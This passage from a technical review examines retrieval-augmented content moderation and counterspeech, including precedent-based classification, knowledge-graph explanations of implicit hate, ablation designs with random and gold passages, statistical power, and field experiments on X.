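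In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) separated the effect of precedents from that of rules. They tested Jev and Laya, two "System One Models", which read ordinary text but return only a choice, a probability or a score. They paired each post with its five nearest precedents, whatever their labels.

In the first three rows of the table, the model had the full list of rules in both conditions and had to name the rule that a post broke or answer "no rules broken". The figures are percentages of correct answers. PluRule uses the rules of Reddit communities, and HateModerate uses Facebook's. The task in the last three rows is only to decide whether a post is offensive or unsafe. Their figures are the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

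| Test | Jev, without → with precedents | Laya, without → with precedents |
|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | 52.7 → 65.1 | 38.1 → 36.7 |
| PluRule, test set | 48.4 → 53.6 | 35.8 → 37.1 |
| HateModerate | 29.4 → 51.6 | 6.2 → 15.5 |
| OLID (tweets) | 0.789 → 0.816 | 0.800 → 0.702 |
| HateXplain (social media posts) | 0.749 → 0.755 | 0.604 → 0.515 |
| ModerationBench (Bluesky posts) | 0.902 → 0.940 | 0.658 → 0.723 |

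Five precedents helped Jev on every test, though hardly at all on HateXplain. The same precedents made Laya clearly worse on OLID and HateXplain, where it flagged many more posts without getting better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. A builder therefore has to test precedents with the model that will use them.

Some of the gains are smaller than they look. Half the PluRule posts break no rule, so always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%, and Jev with precedents beat that by less than 4 points on the test set. Jev did much better in the six largest communities, probably because they have more past cases to search.

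ModerationBench is a text version of the benchmark from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, where the nearest examples had hurt performance. Mazzoni and Failla ranked safe and unsafe posts together by similarity, which may be why their precedents helped. The test may also have been easier because the benchmark includes about 1,000 posts from verified organisations, all of them safe. A news organisation's post will often have another of these as its nearest neighbour.

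In another version of the PluRule test, Jev could choose only among the rules that appeared in the retrieved precedents, plus "no rules broken". Its score on the test set rose to 58% because it found fewer violations, but it named the right rule for fewer than 30% of violations, compared with 44% when it had both the full list and the precedents. A moderation system should therefore always get the full list of rules along with any precedents.

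Mazzoni and Failla also checked whether a model's stated confidence could decide which posts need human review. On ModerationBench, Jev was at least 80% confident about 72% of posts and right about 94% of those. On the PluRule test set, it was that confident about 41% of posts and right about only 68% of those. A platform therefore has to use its own data to set the cutoff for automatic decisions.

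### Tripwires and labelled posts in several languages

*RAR* (Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) uses a document library mainly to detect harmful questions to a chatbot. It mixes invented documents describing harmful intentions, each marked as such, into an ordinary collection. If a user's question retrieves too many marked documents, or one of them ranks first, the system refuses to answer.

RAR blocked 88.8% of unsafe questions, compared with 69.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own refusals, but it also blocked about 26% of safe ones. If 2.7% of posts were unsafe, as in the random Bluesky sample, RAR would wrongly block more than ten harmless posts for every harmful one it caught at the same rates. The tripwires also covered the same subtopics as the test questions. Buonocore and Parimbelli acknowledge that the collection of harmful documents limits how well the method works.

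Mnassri, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *RAG and Recall*, retrieved labelled posts and Wikipedia articles to help a small Llama 3 model detect hate speech in English, French and Arabic. Their system, HS-RAG, beat the same model without retrieval in all three languages but did not match a fine-tuned version. Its overall F1 of 0.89 in Arabic is misleading because hateful posts were rare in the Arabic data, and its F1 on those posts was 0.18. The fine-tuned model scored 0 on them because it labelled almost every post as harmless.

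A second version, HS-MemRAG, keeps its earlier answers and reuses one when a new post is similar enough. This saves time, but no moderator has approved the stored answers, so the system can repeat a mistake on every similar post that follows.

### How a case library goes wrong

Unbalanced labels distort a vote even when every case is correct. *Case as Judge* kept CaseLaw's library at 40,000 cases and varied the ratio between the most and least common labels. When the ratio rose from 1:1 to 8:1, the average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Real records are likely to be even more unbalanced. A random sample of Bluesky posts would give 36 safe cases for each violation, while a log of removals contains no safe cases. A builder can balance the labels when adding cases or, as Class-RAG does, when retrieving them.

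Near-duplicates give one decision several votes. If the library in the example above held two more copies of case A, they would push D and E out of the five nearest, and "high" would win by three votes to one without any new evidence. When three quarters of CaseLaw's library consisted of cases with near-duplicates, its average F1 fell to 69.5%. Viral posts and copied slogans make near-duplicates likely. A program can group near-identical cases and give each group one vote. Adding distinct cases, by contrast, raised the average F1 from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 78.4% with 20,000 and 83.8% with 40,000.

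Past cases become outdated when the policy, the slang or the community changes. Searching for affected cases by similarity will miss some, so it is safer to record which rule each decision relied on. When that rule changes, a program can list every case that relied on it and stop counting them toward new verdicts until a moderator has checked them.

Some past decisions were wrong when they were made. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and judged 16% of them safe. At that error rate, about one in six of a platform's past removals would be a doubtful precedent. Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents can also reproduce past bias, for instance if moderators used to remove one group's slang more readily than another's.

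Surface similarity is the hardest problem because the retriever causes it. "My ex-husband lied to me for years" and "Husbands lie to you for years" share a topic and most of their words. Under Xiaohongshu's revised policy, the first could be exempt as a factual account of one person, while the second generalises about men. CaseLaw's form and thresholds reduce such confusions but cannot rule them out. Pairs of posts that differ only in the detail that decides how a rule applies can test for them. For example, one post might describe a person and the other a whole group, or one might use a slur and the other quote it. If both posts retrieve the same cases and get the same verdict, the system has missed the distinction.

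Precedents make errors easier to trace if the system logs which past cases counted toward each verdict. When a user wins an appeal, a moderator can look up the cases behind the verdict, correct any wrong labels, and rerun the system on other posts that were decided using those cases.

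## Testing whether the retrieved knowledge helps

A system with retrieval can beat one without it for reasons unrelated to the passages it chose. The prompt is longer, the instructions usually change, and a judge may reward any reply that contains a statistic. To test whether the chosen passages help, a builder has to change the passages and keep everything else fixed.

### Five conditions

The same model answers the same posts five times:

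| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | The post alone |
| Random | Passages that the system selected for a different post |
| Lowest-ranked | The last few candidates on this post's list |
| Selected | The passages that the system would normally use |
| Gold | Passages that a person chose for this post |

Using passages retrieved for another post as the random passages keeps their length and style realistic. The other post should attack a different group, because passages about the same group may be useful for both posts. The lowest-ranked passages come from the retriever's list for the post being tested, such as ranks 46 to 50 of 50, and usually share its topic, so comparing them with the selected passages tests the ranking. Comparing the selected passages with random ones tests the whole search.

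The table shows invented results, as the percentage of replies that raters found useful.

| None | Random | Lowest-ranked | Selected | Gold | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 45 | 57 | 60 | Search and ranking both work |
| 40 | 41 | 56 | 56 | 60 | The search works, but the ranking adds nothing |
| 40 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 56 | The gain does not come from what the passages contain |
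| 40 | 40 | 41 | 41 | 60 | Good knowledge would help, but the system fails to find it |
| 40 | 28 | 29 | 35 | 42 | Selection limits the damage, but the model does better without passages |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 41 | 41 | The task needs no knowledge, the model ignores it, or the measure misses the difference |

If random knowledge helps as much as selected knowledge, selection cannot explain the gain. A test without a random condition would miss this. When only no knowledge and selected knowledge are compared, a rise from 40 to 55 looks like successful retrieval, and adding gold knowledge makes it look almost perfect. The human evaluation by Damo and colleagues compared only replies with and without retrieval, and Li and Ouyang's basic comparison used no knowledge, all the candidates and gold knowledge, so neither tested random knowledge. In question answering, Mazuryk and colleagues traced most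 of an apparent benefit from random passages to a badly designed prompt, and the same could happen in moderation.

### MIXGEN and facts from a knowledge graph

An audit of MIXGEN, a method for explaining implicit hate, is one of the few moderation studies to test random knowledge. In *Explaining Toxic Text via Knowledge Enhanced Text Generation*, Sridhar and Yang took some of MIXGEN's knowledge from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of about 34 million facts. Each fact is a pair of things joined by a relation, such as "car – is a – vehicle".

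The program picks out the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a post and looks up the facts attached to each. It then scores every fact:

$$\text{score}=\text{idf}(w)\times\text{weight}(\text{fact})$$

Here idf(w) is higher for rarer words, and ConceptNet assigns the weight to the link. The program turns the 20 highest-scoring facts into short sentences and adds them to the post. BART, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, then writes the stereotype that the post implies. Other versions use human labels, such as whether a post is lewd, or text that GPT-2 wrote about the targeted group. The full MIXGEN system combines the outputs of six such models.

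Sridhar and Yang tested their system on SBIC, a set of posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate forums, and on the tweets from *Latent Hatred*. On SBIC, BLEU rose from 50.5 with BART alone to 64.5 with ConceptNet and 69.6 with the full system. On the *Latent Hatred* tweets, the three scores were 46.0, 46.3 and 46.7.

They ran each model once and did not try random facts in place of the retrieved ones. They also read 200 outputs and judged 122 of the ConceptNet model's explanations accurate, compared with 106 for GPT and 99 for GPT-2. That comparison did not include BART without the retrieved facts, so the difference may come from the model rather than the facts.

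### The Tox-BART audit

In *Tox-BART*, Yadav, Masud and colleagues (2024) replaced the 20 top-ranked facts with the 20 lowest-ranked or 20 random ones. They did the same with StereoKG, a graph of about 4,000 stereotypes collected from Twitter and Reddit, ranking the stereotypes by embedding similarity.

| Knowledge | SBIC, BLEU | SBIC, ROUGE-L | LatentHatred, BLEU | LatentHatred, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
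| None | 72.17 | 70.83 | 38.38 | 17.65 |
| ConceptNet, top-ranked | 68.41 | 66.40 | 47.23 | 36.26 |
| ConceptNet, lowest-ranked | 68.97 | 66.80 | 47.40 | 35.90 |
| ConceptNet, random | 69.69 | 67.47 | 48.34 | 37.18 |
| StereoKG, top-ranked | 63.57 | 61.30 | 46.39 | 35.37 |
| StereoKG, lowest-ranked | 60.31 | 58.09 | 46.92 | 35.94 |
| StereoKG, random | 60.80 | 58.45 | 47.27 | 36.12 |

On LatentHatred, adding facts raised BLEU by 8 to 10 points, and random facts did slightly better than top-ranked ones. Yadav and colleagues made 18 statistical comparisons among the three kinds of facts on this dataset. Only one reached the 5% significance level, about as many as chance would produce. On SBIC, every kind of added knowledge lowered BLEU and ROUGE-L.

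Even the gain on LatentHatred is doubtful, because the two papers report very different scores for BART without any facts. With ConceptNet's top-ranked facts, their BLEU scores are fairly close, at 64.5 and 68.4 on SBIC and 46.3 and 47.2 on LatentHatred. For BART alone, Sridhar and Yang report 50.5 on SBIC and 46.0 on LatentHatred, while Yadav and colleagues report 72.2 and 38.4. Knowledge therefore appears to help greatly on SBIC in Sridhar and Yang's paper, but on LatentHatred in Yadav and colleagues' paper. The 9-point gain on LatentHatred would shrink to about 1 point if it were measured against Sridhar and Yang's score for BART alone.

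Yadav and colleagues suggest that hardware or random variation in training may explain why they could not reproduce MIXGEN's results. They also seem to have used a smaller version of BART. Whatever the reason, a builder should tune the system without retrieved knowledge as carefully as the systems that use it, and run it several times.

Tox-BART, the audit's own alternative, also does poorly under this kind of test. It replaces the facts with labels from a toxicity classifier, such as "threat" or "insult". On SBIC, it scored 64.89 in BLEU with the classifier's real estimates and 64.73 with random numbers instead. Reversing the "severely toxic" label, so that it was wrong, raised BLEU to 74.64, higher than any result in the table.

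### Failed retrieval or useless knowledge?

The strongest objection to the audit is that the knowledge it tested was poor. Two annotators read the top-ranked facts for 20 posts from each dataset and rated how well the facts could help explain the stereotype. On a scale described as having five points, ConceptNet's facts for LatentHatred averaged 0.3 from one annotator and 0.2 from the other. If the top-ranked facts are nearly irrelevant, replacing them with random ones should change little.

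This is unsurprising given how MIXGEN selects facts. One SBIC post is a joke that women are left-handed because they have no rights. The program would look up each keyword separately, and its score doesn't reflect how "left" and "rights" combine into a pun. The audit's "random" ConceptNet facts also came from this keyword-matched pool, so they are a weaker control than facts drawn from the whole graph.

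The reply is persuasive for ConceptNet. The audit shows that this way of selecting facts failed, but it had no gold condition, so it cannot show whether well-chosen facts would have helped.

Annotators rated StereoKG's top-ranked facts as more relevant on LatentHatred (2.35 and 1.15) than on SBIC (0.43 and 0.19), but those facts beat random ones only on SBIC, by 2.8 BLEU points. BART with no facts scored another 8.6 points higher on SBIC, so selection seems only to have reduced the harm from adding facts. The relevance ratings cover too few posts to explain why this happened on SBIC alone, and Yadav and colleagues report no significance tests for that dataset.

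### Tests on newer models

BART has to learn from its training examples how to use added facts, and it may learn to ignore them if most are useless. Current models don't need such training to follow an instruction to use a passage, so the audit's results may not apply to them.

In the closest recent test, Bonaldi and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B no knowledge, retrieved knowledge or gold knowledge. Their dataset of 6,149 counterspeech turns in five languages suits this test because experts marked the text supporting each turn that needed evidence. The replies scored 0.888 with retrieved passages and 0.895 with gold ones on BERTScore, which uses embeddings to measure how similar two texts' words are in meaning. This could mean that the search was nearly as good as an expert, or that BERTScore is barely sensitive to the difference.

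They also found that the replies were faithful to the retrieved text but less so to the gold text, which favours the second explanation. Checking a reply only against the retrieved text can therefore hide a failed search.

Nath and colleagues asked 30 expert annotators to rank replies from their system and three others. The annotators preferred its replies to those of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the criterion. This result strongly supports the system as a whole, but the two systems differed in much more than the evidence they used. None of these tests on newer models included random or lowest-ranked passages, so the question from the Tox-BART audit remains open for current models.

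### What automatic scores and LLM judges miss

Suppose the reference reply is "The census counted about three million Muslims". A reply that changes "three" to "seventeen" keeps six of the seven words and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.86. "Roughly 3m people in Britain follow Islam" is correct but scores 0, because it shares no words with the reference.

BERTScore handles paraphrases better but can give vague explanations high scores. Yadav and colleagues compared Tox-BART with GPT-3.5 on SBIC. GPT-3.5 scored much higher on BERTScore (90.1 against 64.5), while Tox-BART scored much higher on ROUGE-L (63.8 against 15.4). Twenty people then rated both models' explanations of 17 posts, and judged that Tox-BART identified the targeted group 78% of the time and GPT-3.5 49%. For a post claiming that Black people take everything from the shops, GPT-3.5 wrote "Racist stereotype about black people". This is close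 in meaning to the reference, but a moderator could not learn from it which stereotype the post expresses.

Agreement among several overlap scores is weak evidence that added context improves replies. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 ways of giving Llama 2 extra context, such as earlier messages in the thread or the user's past comments. ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore gave broadly consistent results, but the study found that such measures miss much of what people value in a reply. In a crowdsourced experiment, some simple combinations of conversation and user history made replies seem more persuasive, while several other kinds of context made them worse. An abstract for an earlier version of the study, *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cresci, 2024), also notes that human and algorithmic evaluations diverged.

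Overlap scores are also biased toward the gold condition if whoever wrote the reference texts worked from the gold passages, just as they were biased toward XNLG because it copied its sources.

An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it may credit a reply for containing a figure even if the figure is wrong or irrelevant. In a five-condition test, this could make random passages look useful. The judge may also give longer replies higher scores, and the conditions with passages will often produce longer replies.

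Before relying on the judge, a builder can change a number or a country in 50 good replies and count how often the judge picks the original. The builder can also have people rate about 100 of the same pairs without knowing which condition produced each reply. If people prefer replies written with selected passages to those written with random ones and the judge does not, the judge is unsuitable for this comparison.

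### How many posts a test needs

If one system wins a share p of n comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a system wins 57% of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so the system might be worse than its rival. With 1,700 pairs, the interval runs from about 55% to 59%. Damo and colleagues reported a 57% win rate against Wilk and colleagues over 1,697 pairs, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although using more pairs doesn't correct for a biased judge.

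A builder can also calculate in advance how many pairs a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 57%, it needs about 400 pairs, and for 52% it needs about 4,900. At two minutes per pair, a rater can compare selected passages with random ones on 400 posts in about 13 hours. Many teams can manage that, and an LLM judge that has passed the checks above can handle the remaining comparisons.

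These calculations assume that each pair concerns a different post. Several ratings of one post tell a builder less, because an unusually good or bad reply affects all of them. If m people rate each post and their ratings have a correlation of ρ, then N ratings are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the comparison with GPT-3.5, 20 people rated 17 posts, which gives 340 ratings of each model. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, these are worth about 51. Adding posts is usually better than adding raters, especially if the builder wants separate results for each targeted group.

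### A field experiment on X

Finding out what posters do after receiving a reply requires a field experiment, because raters can only judge whether the reply seems persuasive. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) replied to people who had posted hateful content on X in June and July 2024. They assigned 2,664 users at random to one of four kinds of reply or to none. Two kinds were generic messages that people had written in advance. For the other two, Llama 3 70B wrote a reply tailored to the post. In each pair, one reply appealed to empathy and the other warned that hateful posts could damage the user's reputation.

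The researchers followed the users for two weeks. The last column shows how much the toxicity of their posts changed, according to an automatic classifier.

| Reply | Deleted the post (%) | Later hateful posts | Change in toxicity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13 | 9.07 | +3.44 |
| Generic, empathy | 3.94 | 9.20 | +2.99 |
| Generic, warning | 7.72 | 8.04 | +1.88 |
| AI-written, empathy | 3.74 | 8.18 | +9.74 |
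| AI-written, warning | 5.21 | 9.16 | +4.54 |

After adjusting for users' earlier behaviour, the generic warning reduced later hateful posts by 1.03 per user compared with no reply (p = 0.022). The tailored warning led to 0.84 more hateful posts than the generic one (p = 0.032). Users who received the tailored appeal to empathy were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post than users who received no reply (p = 0.035). Their toxicity also rose 2.80 points more than that of users who received the generic appeal (p = 0.048).

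The evidence that AI replies failed to help is stronger than the evidence that they backfired. The main analysis made 18 comparisons. If no reply had any effect, about one would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Four did, but none fell below about 0.003, the threshold under a strict correction for 18 tests.

The experiment is also of little use for judging retrieval, because the model received no evidence and was instructed to write an empathetic reply or a warning in 30 to 40 words. People wrote all the generic replies and a model wrote all the tailored ones, so the effect of tailoring cannot be separated from that of AI authorship. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the tailored replies as AI-written and felt deceived.

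They doubt that the sample was too small, since it was larger than in earlier experiments. But the p-value for the generic warning implies a standard error of about 0.45 posts, so the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 1.3 posts per user (14%) or more. It could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

### Other field evidence

Other field experiments had more encouraging results, though they measured different things. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 AI-written replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Engagement fell by more than 20% for tweets with at least ten views. This suggests that replies can limit a post's reach, but it does not show that the people who posted the tweets changed their behaviour.

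*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) found that such replies reduced hate speech and its amplification. According to a conference abstract by Derksen, the experiment randomly assigned four strategies to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Three of the strategies asked the sender to consider another person's perspective, a request that does not require a statistic.

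*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which used neither AI nor replies. It studied 73,136 users in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hate on X. Half were eligible to see short videos in which celebrities encouraged tolerance. Over 20 weeks, hateful posts fell by 2.5% in that group (p = 0.032), or by an estimated 5.5% among users who received a video. Total posting fell by 4.6%, so the videos may have made people post less without making their posts less hateful. The effect was concentrated among users who had posted relatively little hate before.

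Effects of this size would be very hard to detect in an experiment like the one by Bär and colleagues. None of these field experiments compared replies with and without retrieved evidence, so they cannot show how much a better passage would add to a reply's effect.

### Why good evidence may not change behaviour

A correct statistic can refute a claim without affecting the hostility behind it. Someone who dislikes Muslims and posts a false population figure may drop the figure and find another argument. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) notes that exposure to political opponents often has no effect or increases polarisation, and that arguments against hate may also fail to change beliefs.

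*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter. Plain opinions without insults, even non-factual ones, preceded the least hate, toxicity and extremity. The study was observational, and calm replies may be more common in discussions that were already calming down. Still, the result is a reason to test whether adding evidence to a polite reply improves it.

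The format of counterspeech also limits how much evidence can help. Bär and colleagues note that the chatbot studies reporting changes in belief often involved long conversations, whereas counterspeech is usually a single unrequested message from a stranger. The poster may find it intrusive or distrust whoever sent it. A reply can also prompt another hateful post in the thread, as in an example from *Echoes of Discord* (2025).

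Accurate evidence may still be worthwhile if the reply is meant for other readers. An undecided reader could learn that the invasion claim is false even if the poster ignores the reply. *Echoes of Norms* (2026), for example, examines how counterspeech bots affect bystanders. Before a test, an NGO should decide whether it wants to change the poster's behaviour, inform bystanders or support the people under attack, because the same reply may do well on one of these aims and badly on another.

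A field test of retrieval would randomly assign users to receive no reply, a reply without evidence, or a reply in the same tone and of similar length that includes the selected evidence. It would need about 11,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deleted posts from 7% to 8%. A large platform could run a test of that size, but an NGO could more realistically survey a few hundred bystanders to find out whether they remember the correct fact and still believe the false claim.
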